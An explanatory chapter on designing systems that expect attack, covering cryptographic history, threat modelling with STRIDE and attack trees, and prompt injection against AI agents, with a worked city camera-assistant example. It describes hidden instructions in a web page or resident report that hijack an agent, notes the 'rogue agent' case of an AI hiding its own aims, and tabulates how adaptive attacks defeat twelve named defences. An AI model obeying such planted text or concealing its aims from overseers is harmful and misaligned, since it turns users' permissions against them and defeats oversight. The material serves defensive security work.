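# Designing digital and AI systems on the assumption that they will be attacked

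## What it means to assume a system will be attacked

Security engineering deals with systems that must keep working while somebody tries to make them fail. It starts from the adversarial assumption that intelligent opponents will attack a system and that some of their attacks will succeed. A designer who accepts this has to ask both what the system does for its users and what a capable opponent could make it do. Military cryptographers worked this way in the nineteenth century. The US Air Force applied the same assumption to shared computers in the early 1970s, and engineers now apply it to AI models that read outside material and act on it.

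### Failure by chance and failure by intent

Most engineering guards against accidents. In March 2012 a power failure corrupted some data at one of Google's data centres in Belgium. Investigators found that a cat had damaged a nearby power supply. *Understanding Adversaries*, by Adkins, Huska and Barnason, compares this with a case from August 1986, when the systems administrator Clifford Stoll noticed a small accounting error on a laboratory's computers. The error led him to spend ten months tracking someone who was stealing US government secrets. Google could respond to the cat by protecting its cables better, since a cat would not search for a section that was still unprotected, as a spy would.

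The usual defence against accidents is redundancy, which *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) defines as doing things independently enough times that at least one succeeds. If each of *n* servers fails on a given day with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all of them is *pⁿ*. With *p* at one in a hundred, three servers reduce the risk to one in a million. But servers that run the same software share its flaws. If an attacker finds a flaw and sends the same input to all three, the chance of losing them all is close to one, whatever *p* is. Having separate teams write the program from one specification helps less than one might hope, because programmers easily misread a specification in the same way.

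When a system is under attack, rare faults are no safer than common ones. A program that mishandles one input in a billion will pass any ordinary test and serve honest users for years, but once an attacker finds that input, they can send it repeatedly.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, a mid-1990s paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, contrasts Murphy's computer, an ordinary one on which whatever can go wrong sometimes does, with Satan's computer, which is controlled by an opponent and gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In one of the paper's examples, a large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep paying out small sums while its mainframes did their overnight work. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key so that they could check it. But nothing tied the PIN to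 the account number on the same strip. A man with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money without having to break the encryption. He then taught others to do the same. Random damage to the strip would hardly ever have produced a valid account number alongside a working PIN.

Even very short programs fail in this way. Anderson and Needham were writing about cryptographic protocols, exchanges of about two to five messages by which computers identify one another. Needham had co-designed one in 1978, and it took seventeen years for a researcher named Lowe to publish the following attack on it. Alice starts a legitimate exchange with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie re-encrypts her opening message and sends it to Bob, who thinks Alice is contacting him. Bob replies with a secret number encrypted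 so that only Alice can read it. Charlie forwards the reply to Alice, who takes it for Charlie's own, decrypts it and sends him the number. Charlie then sends the number to Bob, which convinces Bob that he is talking to Alice. The attack is like the old trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two at once and relaying their moves. It works even though Alice and Bob both follow the protocol exactly. The repair was to put the names of the parties inside the messages.

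*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) says that security differs from other fields because its failures occur despite the best practice of the day, while failures elsewhere usually come from engineering errors. That fits the 1978 protocol but gives most systems too much credit. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and electricity meters which found that most real security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management. One prepayment meter system protected the value encoded in a customer's token but not the tariff, so people could make tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever.

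### Hijacking, abuse and militarisation

Some attackers already have legitimate access to the system, and a defence that works against outsiders may do nothing to stop them.

Hijacking means that an outsider gains control of all or part of a system. In 2015 the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Bashar al-Assad's government, took over a network of servers that delivered the US Army's website and used it to show visitors a pro-Assad message. The group had no right to use those servers, so the obvious remedy was stronger access controls.

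Abuse means that a person with legitimate access uses a system, often as designed, to harm others. Adkins and colleagues describe stalkerware, spying software that often sells for as little as $20 and records sound and video from the victim's phone. The person who installs it is often someone close to the victim, such as a spouse, who already has access to the phone, so stronger access controls do little to stop them.

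Militarisation means turning a civilian system to military or coercive state ends, whether by seizure, legal order, contract or theft. Legitimate access is harder to define here because a state can authorise itself. *Who is the Opponent?*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes both lawful access and break-ins. Through Prism, a programme that newspapers exposed in 2013, the US National Security Agency collected data from Gmail and other services using a channel meant for the FBI's court-approved wiretaps. An analyst only had to click a tab stating a belief that the target was not a US person to read a foreigner's mail. Yahoo fought the arrangement in court and lost. The agency's British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into Belgacom, Belgium's main telephone company, in 2010–11. It took over the computers of three technical staff and used their administrator rights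 to install malware on dozens of servers, which gave it large quantities of mobile roaming traffic.

Some cases fit more than one category. The contractor NSO Group sold phone-surveillance software to governments, reportedly for use against terrorists and criminals, and some of those governments used it against journalists and activists. This is abuse, because the governments had bought the software openly, and it is clearly also state coercion. It is not militarisation, because NSO Group did not build the software for civilian use.

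### How the principle developed

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published an article on military cryptography in 1883 that set out six requirements for a cipher system. The second was that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie in the choice of keys alone and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. An army can change a key far more easily than it can replace a whole cipher system. Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs assumed that the opponent knew the full design but was still an outsider who intercepted telegrams.

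The next step was to treat a system's own users as possible attackers. James P. Anderson (1972), a different Anderson, reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* on a panel that had studied how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. The panel found that manufacturers had assumed a benign environment in which any apparent violation was an accident. Their controls contained errors and did little against a user who deliberately wrote a program to get at other people's data. Guarding entry to the system doesn't stop such a user, who already has an account. In the second volume, Anderson remarks that people often dismissed talk of a planted agent as paranoid. The panel settled on the term "malicious user" partly to avoid futile arguments about motive, since a foreign spy and a disgruntled clerk call for the same defence.

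The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism outside the untrusted part that checks every request against a policy. In the 1972 design the policy is a table. Each row stands for a user or program, each column for a file, device or other program, and each cell lists the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- nobody can tamper with it;
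- no request can go around it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely, which no large AI model is.

The panel found that a Honeywell operating system of the day met none of these conditions. It suspended its memory checks while most of its own code ran on a user's behalf, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. The panel also acknowledged that a reference monitor relies on other safeguards to identify users correctly and protect the building and the cables, and that a trap door hidden by a programmer in the underlying software can defeat the whole scheme.

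In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, moved from a single mechanism to general rules. Penetration exercises on many different general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder connected the difficulty with the negative form of the requirement. One can show that a system does something by running it, but to show that it permits no unauthorised act one has to rule out everything else. In place of a method they offered eight principles drawn from experience:

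- *Economy of mechanism.* Keep the design small and simple. Normal users never try improper paths, so normal use will not reveal them, and somebody has to find them by inspection.
- *Fail-safe defaults.* Refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake then tends to shut out a legitimate user, which people notice quickly, while the opposite mistake lets an intruder in unnoticed.
- *Complete mediation.* Check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
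- *Open design.* Do not depend on the attacker's ignorance of how the system works.
- *Separation of privilege.* Where feasible, require two keys and give them to different people or programs, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes.
- *Least privilege.* Let each program and each user hold only the authority that the job needs.
- *Least common mechanism.* Share as little machinery between users as possible, because shared parts can leak information or let one user interfere with another.
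- *Psychological acceptability.* Make the controls match the user's own picture of the system, or people will use them wrongly.

Researchers still use Saltzer and Schroeder's list of design principles to assess new proposals. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on the risks of scanning the contents of people's own devices, goes through the list and traces open design back to Kerckhoffs. Open design was the disputed principle. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that people used to military systems often wanted to keep the design secret, since secrecy makes attacks harder and more likely to be detected. The two sides disagreed about whether to publish the design, but generally agreed that the protection should hold even if the design leaked.

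These older texts relied on getting some crucial part right, whether a key or a small checking mechanism. Engineers have since added a more pessimistic rule, "assume breach", which means designing as though an attacker already controls some part of the system and limiting the damage that can result. The 1972 panel had already seen the reason for this in computer networks, where machines accepted each other's messages as valid, so one captured machine might compromise all the rest. *Beyond Security-by-design* (2025) extends the argument to national infrastructure, smart cities and intelligent transport. Such systems combine old and new software from so many suppliers that some elements will be untrusted or compromised at any given moment, so engineers have to learn to secure a system that is already compromised.

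Zero trust is the best-known attempt to build office networks along these lines. On a traditional company network, a laptop inside the perimeter could reach a great deal. Remote work, personal devices and cloud services have put many users and machines outside that perimeter. *Zero Trust Architecture*, by Rose and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore moves the defences from the network's edge to each individual resource. It adds the rule that being on the company's premises, or using a device the company owns, is not enough to be trusted. The system checks both the person and the device before it opens a session. Some component still has to be trusted to decide who gets in, and SecurityWeek reports NIST's warning that subversion of this "policy engine" would be damaging. The policy engine is smaller than the network that used to be trusted,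 and the three conditions of 1972 apply to it.

### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions, such as searching a mailbox or booking a room. Prompt injection is the placing of text in material that an AI model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, a web page with a recipe for leek soup might include a line, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI model that reads the page to finish with a compliment to leeks. If someone asks an agent to summarise the page and the agent follows that instruction, the summary will give the ingredients and method and then praise leeks.

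The trick works because the model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which words the model should follow. A web browser can display the same recipe without following instructions written in it. A language model learns in training to distinguish instructions from other text, and it can get this wrong. If it does so only once in a thousand pages, ordinary users may never notice, but an attacker can keep rewording the hidden instruction until it works and then put it on as many pages as he likes.

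Prompt injection is a form of hijacking because the recipe's author has no account, password or access to the user's computer, yet the agent acts with the user's permissions. The mailbox or booking system therefore receives a request that looks legitimate. The attacker may need only a sentence on a web page, whereas the malicious user of 1972 needed an account and some programming skill. The leeks did no harm because the agent could only write a summary. If it could also have sent mail, the recipe's author might have used the hidden line to request the contents of the inbox.

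### Why the assumption has to be specific

Anyone who tried to defend a system against every possible attack would never finish building it. Designers can make some components, such as cryptography, resist all reasonable adversaries, but Ross Anderson argues that nobody can protect a complex real-world system against every possible threat and still get useful work out of it at a reasonable cost. Government attackers are the clearest example. Keeping out a state that badly wants an organisation's data may cost far more than the organisation can spend, so Adkins and colleagues aim instead to make such an attacker spend heavily and run a greater risk of exposure.

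The designer has to decide which attackers to expect. Anderson sorts them by motive into governments, criminals, researchers who hunt for flaws, and people with personal reasons, such as bullies and stalkers. The biggest service companies have to worry about all four, while most firms and individuals face only some of them. He also wants designers to ask how certain they are about who their opponents are, and how that might change over the system's life.

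People often misjudge what would interest an attacker. In January 2010 Google disclosed that it had been attacked from China. The same campaign had hit at least twenty organisations, many of which had not thought any state would be interested in them. In 2018 analysts noticed that a public map from the fitness company Strava revealed the locations of secret military bases in Syria, because US troops had recorded their workouts with the service.

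A threat model is a written account of what the designer wants to protect, from whom, what those attackers are able to do, and what the design leaves out. Writing down these guesses lets other people dispute them. Anderson and Needham thought explicitness was the most important principle, and asked designers to state their starting assumptions as well as their goals. If the British bank had written that its cash machines relied on nobody being able to alter a card, somebody might have pointed out that card-encoding machines existed.

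## Deciding which attackers to design for

Threat modelling means producing a threat model, ideally while the design is still easy to change. In *Threat modeling*, Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020) describe it through four questions from Adam Shostack, who led threat modelling at Microsoft: what is the team building, what can go wrong, what should the team do about it, and was the work good enough? A team can answer them in six steps. It lists what it wants to protect, draws how data moves through the system, marks the trust boundaries (the lines across which data or requests need checking), lists threats, ranks them, and records what it has left out.

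### A city's camera and traffic assistant

An invented city's traffic office uses an AI agent to handle reports of blocked junctions and broken lights. Residents submit the reports through a public web form and can attach a photograph. The agent reads each report, searches the city's camera footage to see what happened, and replies to the resident. It can search by place and time, by number plate, or by a photograph of a person. The city has 4,000 cameras and keeps their footage for 30 days, which comes to 2.88 million hours of video. The agent can also change the timing of traffic signals, but a separate device at each junction prevents conflicting green lights whatever the agent requests.

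Operators in a control room also send requests to the same assistant. One outside company supplies the cameras and maintains them over the internet, and another supplies the AI model. At first, the assistant uses a single account that can search all the footage, whether a request comes from an operator or from a resident's report.

The city's list of things to protect should put people's movements first, because anyone who can search 4,000 cameras for one face can learn where that person lives, works and worships. An hour of stolen video from an empty junction, by contrast, hurts nobody. The list should also include the signals, because an attacker who holds the main roads on red can delay ambulances. It should include the reports, which contain names and addresses, and the log of past searches, which the city would need to find out who had misused the system. Most of the people at risk are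 passers-by who have never used the service, so the team won't hear from them unless it asks.

### Drawing the data flows

A data flow diagram consists of outside parties, processes, data stores, and the flows between them. In the city's diagram, the outside parties are the residents, the operators and the supplier's cameras. The processes are the assistant, the program that searches footage and the signal controller. Two data stores hold the reports and the footage.

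Ten flows connect these parts. Residents' reports go to the report store and then to the assistant, which sends back replies. Operators send requests and receive answers. The cameras feed the footage store, which feeds the search program. The assistant sends queries to the search program and receives results. It also sends new timings to the signal controller.

The team then marks the trust boundaries. One is at the public form, where anyone can write anything, and another is at the supplier's maintenance connection. A third separates the assistant from the search program and the signal controller, because a stranger's text may have prompted the assistant's request. Designers easily forget a boundary once data has crossed it, but a stranger's report is still untrusted after a week in the city's own database.

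For an agent, the diagram has to show everything its tools allow, which the project's documents may not fully cover. *ACaM* (2026) compares ways of listing an agent's capabilities, scoring each list from 0 to 1 for completeness and accuracy. Over ten ordinary agents, a language model working alone averaged 0.81, conventional code analysis 0.94, and the two together 0.97. Code analysis did worse on some agents, scoring only 0.69 on one with a deliberately added flaw, where the language model scored 0.92 and the combination got everything right. Asking a language model what an agent can do is a poor substitute for analyzing its code, though it can fill gaps.

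### Listing threats with STRIDE

STRIDE is a Microsoft method for finding threats by going through a diagram element by element. Its name comes from the initials of six threat categories. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, defines them much as follows. The examples come from the city.

- *Spoofing* is passing oneself off as another user or program. Someone connects a false camera that feeds invented footage into the store.
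- *Tampering* is changing data or software without permission. The driver in a crash gets somebody to alter the recording.
- *Repudiation* is being able to deny an action. An operator looks up a former partner and later blames the assistant. Since every search runs under the assistant's one account, nobody can prove otherwise.
- *Information disclosure* is obtaining private information. A resident receives a reply that includes a stranger's movements.
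- *Denial of service* is making something unavailable to the people who need it. A prankster sends 50,000 reports, and the assistant spends the day reading them.
- *Elevation of privilege* is gaining access that the system normally withholds. A resident who may only file reports uses hidden text to run a citywide search.

Not every category applies to every element. For instance, people may tamper with a data store, but it cannot impersonate anyone. Applying Microsoft's scheme to the city gives sixty combinations to examine.

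| Kind of element | Number in the city | Categories that apply | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | 3 | Spoofing, repudiation | 6 |
| Process | 3 | All six | 18 |
| Data store | 2 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 6 |
| Data flow | 10 | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 30 |

Each combination has its own checklist, so the number of threats grows much faster than the diagram. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, diagrams averaging 14 elements produced an average of 214 applicable threats. Analysts save time by examining one element and applying the result to others of the same type. In the city, this could hide the most important difference, because residents' reports and operators' requests both reach the assistant as data flows, but only the reports contain text from strangers.

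### Threats to agents

STRIDE predates AI agents, and an analyst who knows only its six categories may not think of prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, therefore issued a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which introduces the list, includes a known incident for six of the ten entries. Here is what each could mean for the city.

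| OWASP entry | In the city |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in a report makes the assistant look for a person instead of a pothole |
| Tool misuse | The assistant uses its legitimate signal control to block a main road |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A resident's report gets the benefit of an account meant for operators |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the search program arrives with malicious code in it |
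| Unexpected code execution | Does not apply unless the city lets the assistant write and run programs |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false report stays in the store and misleads the assistant weeks later |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Does not apply until the city connects the assistant to another agent |
| Cascading failures | One false report of a flood changes the signals, and the resulting jam prompts hundreds of real reports |
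| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident, well-written explanation persuades an operator to approve a harmful change |
| Rogue agents | The assistant pursues aims of its own and hides what it is doing |

The entries overlap. An attacker who plants text to make an agent find a person hijacks the agent's goal, misuses its search tool and abuses its account in a single attack. A team that counted these as three threats would exaggerate its risk and might buy three defences where one would do. The list is more useful for reminding people of threats than for sorting them into separate categories. Because it is based on incidents, its entries are hard to dismiss as far-fetched, but it favours attacks that somebody has already tried.

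### Grading attackers by what they control

A list of threats does not show who could carry them out. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) grades attackers by which part of an agent's surroundings they control.

- **A1** controls only text that reaches the agent, such as a web page, a message or the output of a tool. In the city, anybody who files a report has this much control.
- **A2** can also change the descriptions from which the agent learns what its tools do. This attacker might add a line to the search program's description saying that every search requires a copy to an outside address.
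- **A3** runs a whole agent that takes part in the work. If the city let the bus company's agent pass tasks to the assistant, whoever controlled the bus company's agent would have this grade.
- **A4** controls a tool or service that carries out the agent's requests. A signal controller in such hands could accept one timing and apply another.
- **A5** influences the model itself, through its weights (the numbers that training produces), through further training, or through some other lasting compromise. The model then plans maliciously without needing a hidden instruction.

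The grade helps a designer decide which defences are worth having. Training the model to ignore instructions in residents' reports may help against A1. It does nothing against A4, who can change the signals after the model has behaved perfectly, and it may not help against A5, who may have undone the training. Wei and Xiong treat the model at every grade as a "talented, corruptible employee" whose proposals somebody else must check. They assume that no attacker controls the parts that issue permissions and do the checking, so those parts need the most careful protection.

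Some of the higher grades are more plausible than they sound. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. About two in five let anyone use their tools without identifying themselves. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used a standard login scheme and found at least one flaw in each server's login. Being able to use a tool isn't the same as controlling the server behind it, but these servers don't appear to be carefully defended.

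The scale grades attackers by position, not by skill or money. A teenager and a foreign intelligence service both count as A1 when they file a report, though the service can try many more wordings and may eventually reach A4. The scale also has no grade for an operator who takes a bribe, because the system already does what operators ask, so they don't need control over the text, the tools or the model. The city has to add insiders to its list separately.

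### Ranking threats with an attack tree

To rank threats, the team needs some idea of how likely each one is, and it can use the resources an attacker would need as a practical guide. An attack tree sets these out, with the attacker's goal at the top, the alternative routes to it branching off below, and each route divided into the steps it requires.

An attacker who wants to follow a named person across the city has three options. The prices here are invented. Bribing an operator would cost $5,000. Filing a report with the person's photograph and a hidden instruction for the assistant to list every sighting in its reply would cost $50 in time and a prepaid phone. Breaking into the camera supplier would cost $40,000, of which $25,000 is for entering the company's network and $15,000 is for getting from there to the city's footage.

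Where the attacker can choose between routes, the goal costs as much as the cheapest one. Where a route needs several steps together, the costs add up:

cost of the goal = min(5,000, 50, 25,000 + 15,000) = $50

Now suppose the city narrows the assistant's rights, so that a resident's report can start a search only of cameras near the place it mentions. To follow someone across the city, the attacker has to file hundreds of believable reports about different junctions, which adds an $8,000 step:

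cost of the goal = min(5,000, 50 + 8,000, 25,000 + 15,000) = $5,000

Bribery is now the cheapest route. The $8,000 obstacle has raised the attacker's cost by only $4,950, because a sensible attacker will stop using the form and look for an operator who needs money. Making the form even safer would not raise this attacker's cost any further. If the city also required two operators to approve any citywide search, bribery would cost $10,000 and planted text would again be the cheapest route, at $8,050.

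To reach these conclusions, the team mostly needs prices of the right order of magnitude. In the original design, planted text would still be the cheapest route if it cost ninety times the estimate. Once the narrower rights are in place, bribery stays cheapest at any price below $8,050.

The wording of the attacker's goal can change which attack is cheapest. Suppose bribing an operator costs $5,000 per name, while breaking into the supplier costs $40,000 and lets the attacker follow any number of people. The break-in is cheaper if the attacker wants to follow more than eight people. A city worried about a jealous spouse should therefore draw a different attack tree from a city worried about a government tracking protesters. Costs also depend on the attacker. An operator who wants to follow a former partner doesn't need to bribe anyone, and a state may care less about $40,000 than about getting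 caught.

A ranking of attacks should consider harm as well as cost to the attacker, since a cheap attack may do little harm. Many teams score severity with CVSS, a standard formula whose inputs include the access an attack requires. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applies STRIDE to several uses of language models and shows how much such scores depend on the setting. The score for an attack that wastes a model's paid computing time rose when the attacker no longer needed high privileges. The city would be in the more exposed position because anyone can make its assistant read a report. It should therefore check the conditions behind a published severity score before using it.

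### Recording decisions and omissions

A ranked list becomes useful when somebody decides what to do about each threat. The team can remove the feature that makes the threat possible, reduce the risk, pass it to someone else by contract, or accept it. Part of the city's record might look like this.

| Threat | Attacker | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a report starts a citywide search | A1 | Reduce: limit searches that begin with a report |
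| An operator sells searches | Insider | Reduce: require two approvals for a citywide search |
| Someone reaches the footage through the camera supplier | A4 | Reduce: close the maintenance connection except during agreed repairs |
| Someone tampers with the model's training | A5 | Accept for now: review if the city changes its model |
| All signals at a junction turn green | A1 to A3 | No further work: the device at the junction prevents it |

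Each line also needs a named owner and a review date. The last two lines deserve as much care as the others because later readers learn from them what the design depends on. If an engineer proposes removing the junction devices to save money, the record shows which danger would return.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) contains a compact example of such a record. Goel assumes that agents mean well but make mistakes, that attackers can influence them only through untrusted input, and that the underlying machines and services work as intended. The analysis excludes software flaws in those systems, tampering with the model's training and attacks on hardware. It covers roughly A1 on Wei and Xiong's scale, so a reader worried about a compromised supplier can tell that they need a different analysis. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) note in *A descriptive study of assumptions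 in STRIDE security threat modeling* that analysts tend to leave their assumptions unstated.

### How many threats the methods find

Scandariato and colleagues measured how well 57 master's students in computer science used STRIDE under laboratory conditions, without a comparison group. In the first two years, ten teams analysed an online newspaper system that had no security controls yet. The average team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. About four in five reported threats were correct, but the teams found only 36% of those they should have found. Finding each correct threat took about 33 minutes, not counting the time to write it up.

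Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with logins and access rules and found 31% of the threats. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and do not seem to have realised how much they were missing.

Professionals might do better, although the students had more training than Microsoft's practitioners, who reportedly received at most two hours. A bigger limitation is that the researchers checked reports against Microsoft's own catalogue, so a valid threat from outside it would have counted as a mistake. The study measures how completely people apply STRIDE, and can't show how many real attacks STRIDE itself would miss.

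Attack trees have had less testing. Scandariato and colleagues mention an experiment with 63 students in which Opdahl and Sindre compared attack trees with misuse cases, which are short stories about how someone might abuse a function. The students seemed to find more threats with attack trees.

Language models may catch threats that people miss, since they can work through long checklists without getting tired. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two applications deliberately built with flaws. The researchers' own tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, covered 65 of the 70 known flaws. Microsoft's conventional tool covered 39 and missed all ten flaws in the AI customer-support feature of one application, a mock bank. However, the researchers did not count false alarms, and a tool that lists enough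 threats will include most of the real ones. The 65 also includes the combined results of two runs on the bank. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training, although the researchers renamed them.

AI tools have done less well in comparisons with human experts. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, collected 56 threat models from six AI tools for two biometric identification systems. The results resembled human work to some extent but scored low, especially on the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports a similar outcome for 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The LLMs worked fast and suggested some plausible threats beyond the known ones, but lacked the experts' depth.

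One weakness of language models is that they can miss some of a threat's consequences. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), models sorted threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories, and almost all of them classified eavesdropping on an unprotected link only as information disclosure. The industry's standards body also lists spoofing and tampering, since the missing protection exposes the link to those as well.

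*ThreatForest* (2026) presents AI agents that draw whole attack trees. A panel of AI raters scored every part of the output well below 0.75, the score for "good", and the agents may also invent attack steps irrelevant to the system. Newer models have surpassed most of the models tested and would probably find more threats. For now, it is sensible to let a model propose threats and have people who know the system remove the ones that do not apply.

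The choice of threat-modeling method also affects which threats a team finds. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three methods designed with AI in mind to one firm's system for reading customers' emails and writing market reports. All three revealed ways to poison the data, and two revealed prompt injection. None revealed a threat from the software supply chain or from excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more freedom to act than its job needs. OWASP ranked excessive agency sixth in its 2025 list for language models and third in 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in The Next Web. A team that relied on any of these methods could have finished its analysis without asking whether the AI should be able to take a given action.

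### Why threat models fail in use

A threat model describes a system at one point in time. The city might write a good one in spring, connect the assistant to the bus company's agent in autumn, and never update the document, even though an entry marked "does not apply" now applies. The threat model can also become outdated without any decision by the city, because a supplier may change what a tool does while keeping its name and inputs the same. A review date helps less than a rule that nobody may add a tool, a data source or a new group of users without revising the threat model.

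Another common mistake is to assume that users are honest and controls work. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams in Scandariato and colleagues' study wrote requirements for logins and access. They assumed that some login existed and made no plans for an access rule failing. After the STRIDE exercise, the same teams asked for limits on login sessions, monitoring of suspicious attempts, and encryption in case an insider got around the rules. The evidence is weak because there were only four teams, but it suggests that even an incomplete analysis can change how people design.

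Many threat models also end up as lists that nobody acts on. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2025) found that organisations still struggle to set the scope of threat modelling, obtain documents about their own systems and follow up on the results systematically. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues surveyed seven developers, who wanted threats to go straight into the ticketing system they use for other work, with a clear owner for each. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", but after learning about a threat, a team still has to assign someone to fix it.

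Some engineers object that the exercise wastes money, because people in a meeting can always imagine something worse. The objection has some force. At the pace of the students in the Scandariato study, a single analyst would need up to 26 working days to cover every threat to the system in the largest diagram, and most of those threats would never happen. A vivid threat, such as every light at a city junction turning green, can also draw money away from a dull but likely one, such as an underpaid operator.

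The usual reply is that a team can consider many attacks as long as it ranks them before spending money, because imagining an attack is quick and building a defence is expensive. The city can dismiss the green-light threat in a minute because of the device at the junction, and the tree shows when to stop improving the public form. This answers most of the objection, but ranking works only on threats that somebody has listed. If the city's team did no better than the students, its list would leave out about two thirds of the threats. Some money should therefore go to measures that limit the damage from attacks nobody predicted, such as keeping footage for 7 days instead of 30.

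## Treating the AI model as a part that can be hijacked

The cheapest attack on the city's original design is a $50 report with an instruction hidden in it. Developers have been working on models that ignore such instructions since about 2022, when the term "prompt injection" appeared. The models of autumn 2026 resist them much better than those of the previous winter, but not every time. Several groups of security researchers have concluded that designers should expect attackers to hijack the model and should put the decisive safeguards elsewhere.

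### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Web developers have dealt with a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose the program behind the city's public form builds a command by pasting in whatever the resident typed as a street name. A resident who types a quotation mark followed by their own command may get the database to run it and return every report in the store. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

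The remedy was the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the street name separately to fill the blank. The database interprets the command before it fills in the name, so nothing in the name can change the command. If a resident types a command instead of a street name, the database searches for a street with that name and finds none.

A language model has no separate place for data, so it receives instructions and the material it is meant to read as one run of text. It splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all the previous ones, using the same calculation no matter who wrote them. For this reason, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may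 be worse)*. David C wrote the article in December 2025 after meeting many web security specialists who expected the kind of fix used for SQL injection to work for prompt injection too.

Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to disregard any instructions between them. This makes attacks harder, but the markers are just more tokens in the sequence, and the training works for most texts and fails for some. The database's protection doesn't depend on training, because the database cannot run the street name as a command.

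A model that ignored every instruction in the text it reads would also be a poor agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a software bug report. The agent finds that the bug depends on a second one and sensibly summarises both. In the city, a resident might write "check the north camera, there's a tree in front of the south one", which is a helpful instruction from a stranger. Telling it from an attack requires knowing who wrote it and how far it would change the task, and the words alone don't reliably show either. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. A resident who reports an imaginary flood gives no instruction, but may still get the signals changed.

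David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", whose confusion designers can only make rarer and less harmful. To judge the possible harm, the designer should imagine giving the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use. A system whose security can't tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions may be the wrong place for a language model.

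The city's assistant has two powers, and this test gives a different result for each. An attacker who controlled the traffic signals could delay an ambulance, which is serious, but operators could override the timings, so the city might accept that risk. An attacker who could search 4,000 cameras for a face could find out where a woman in hiding sleeps, and nobody could undo that. The city should not let a model that reads the public's reports run that search.

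Nobody has proved that a language model can never keep instructions and data apart, but David C says there is a good chance the problem will never be properly solved. He also warns buyers to beware of any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection. Filters that block known phrases are especially weak because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

### How twelve defences did against adaptive attacks

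Before October 2025, many defences had excellent published results, but their developers had mostly tested them on fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that took no account of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of these defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. The research team came largely from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to prevent prompt injection and others to prevent jailbreaks, in which the user gets a model to break its maker's rules.

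The researchers used four kinds of attacker, three of them automated. The first calculated from the model's internals which changes of wording would help the attack. The second was a language model that learned from rewards for successful attacks. The third kept the best attempts of each round and varied them. The fourth was a crowd of more than 500 people in an online competition.

| Approach | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
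|---|---|---|
| Add wording or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Train the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Screen text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
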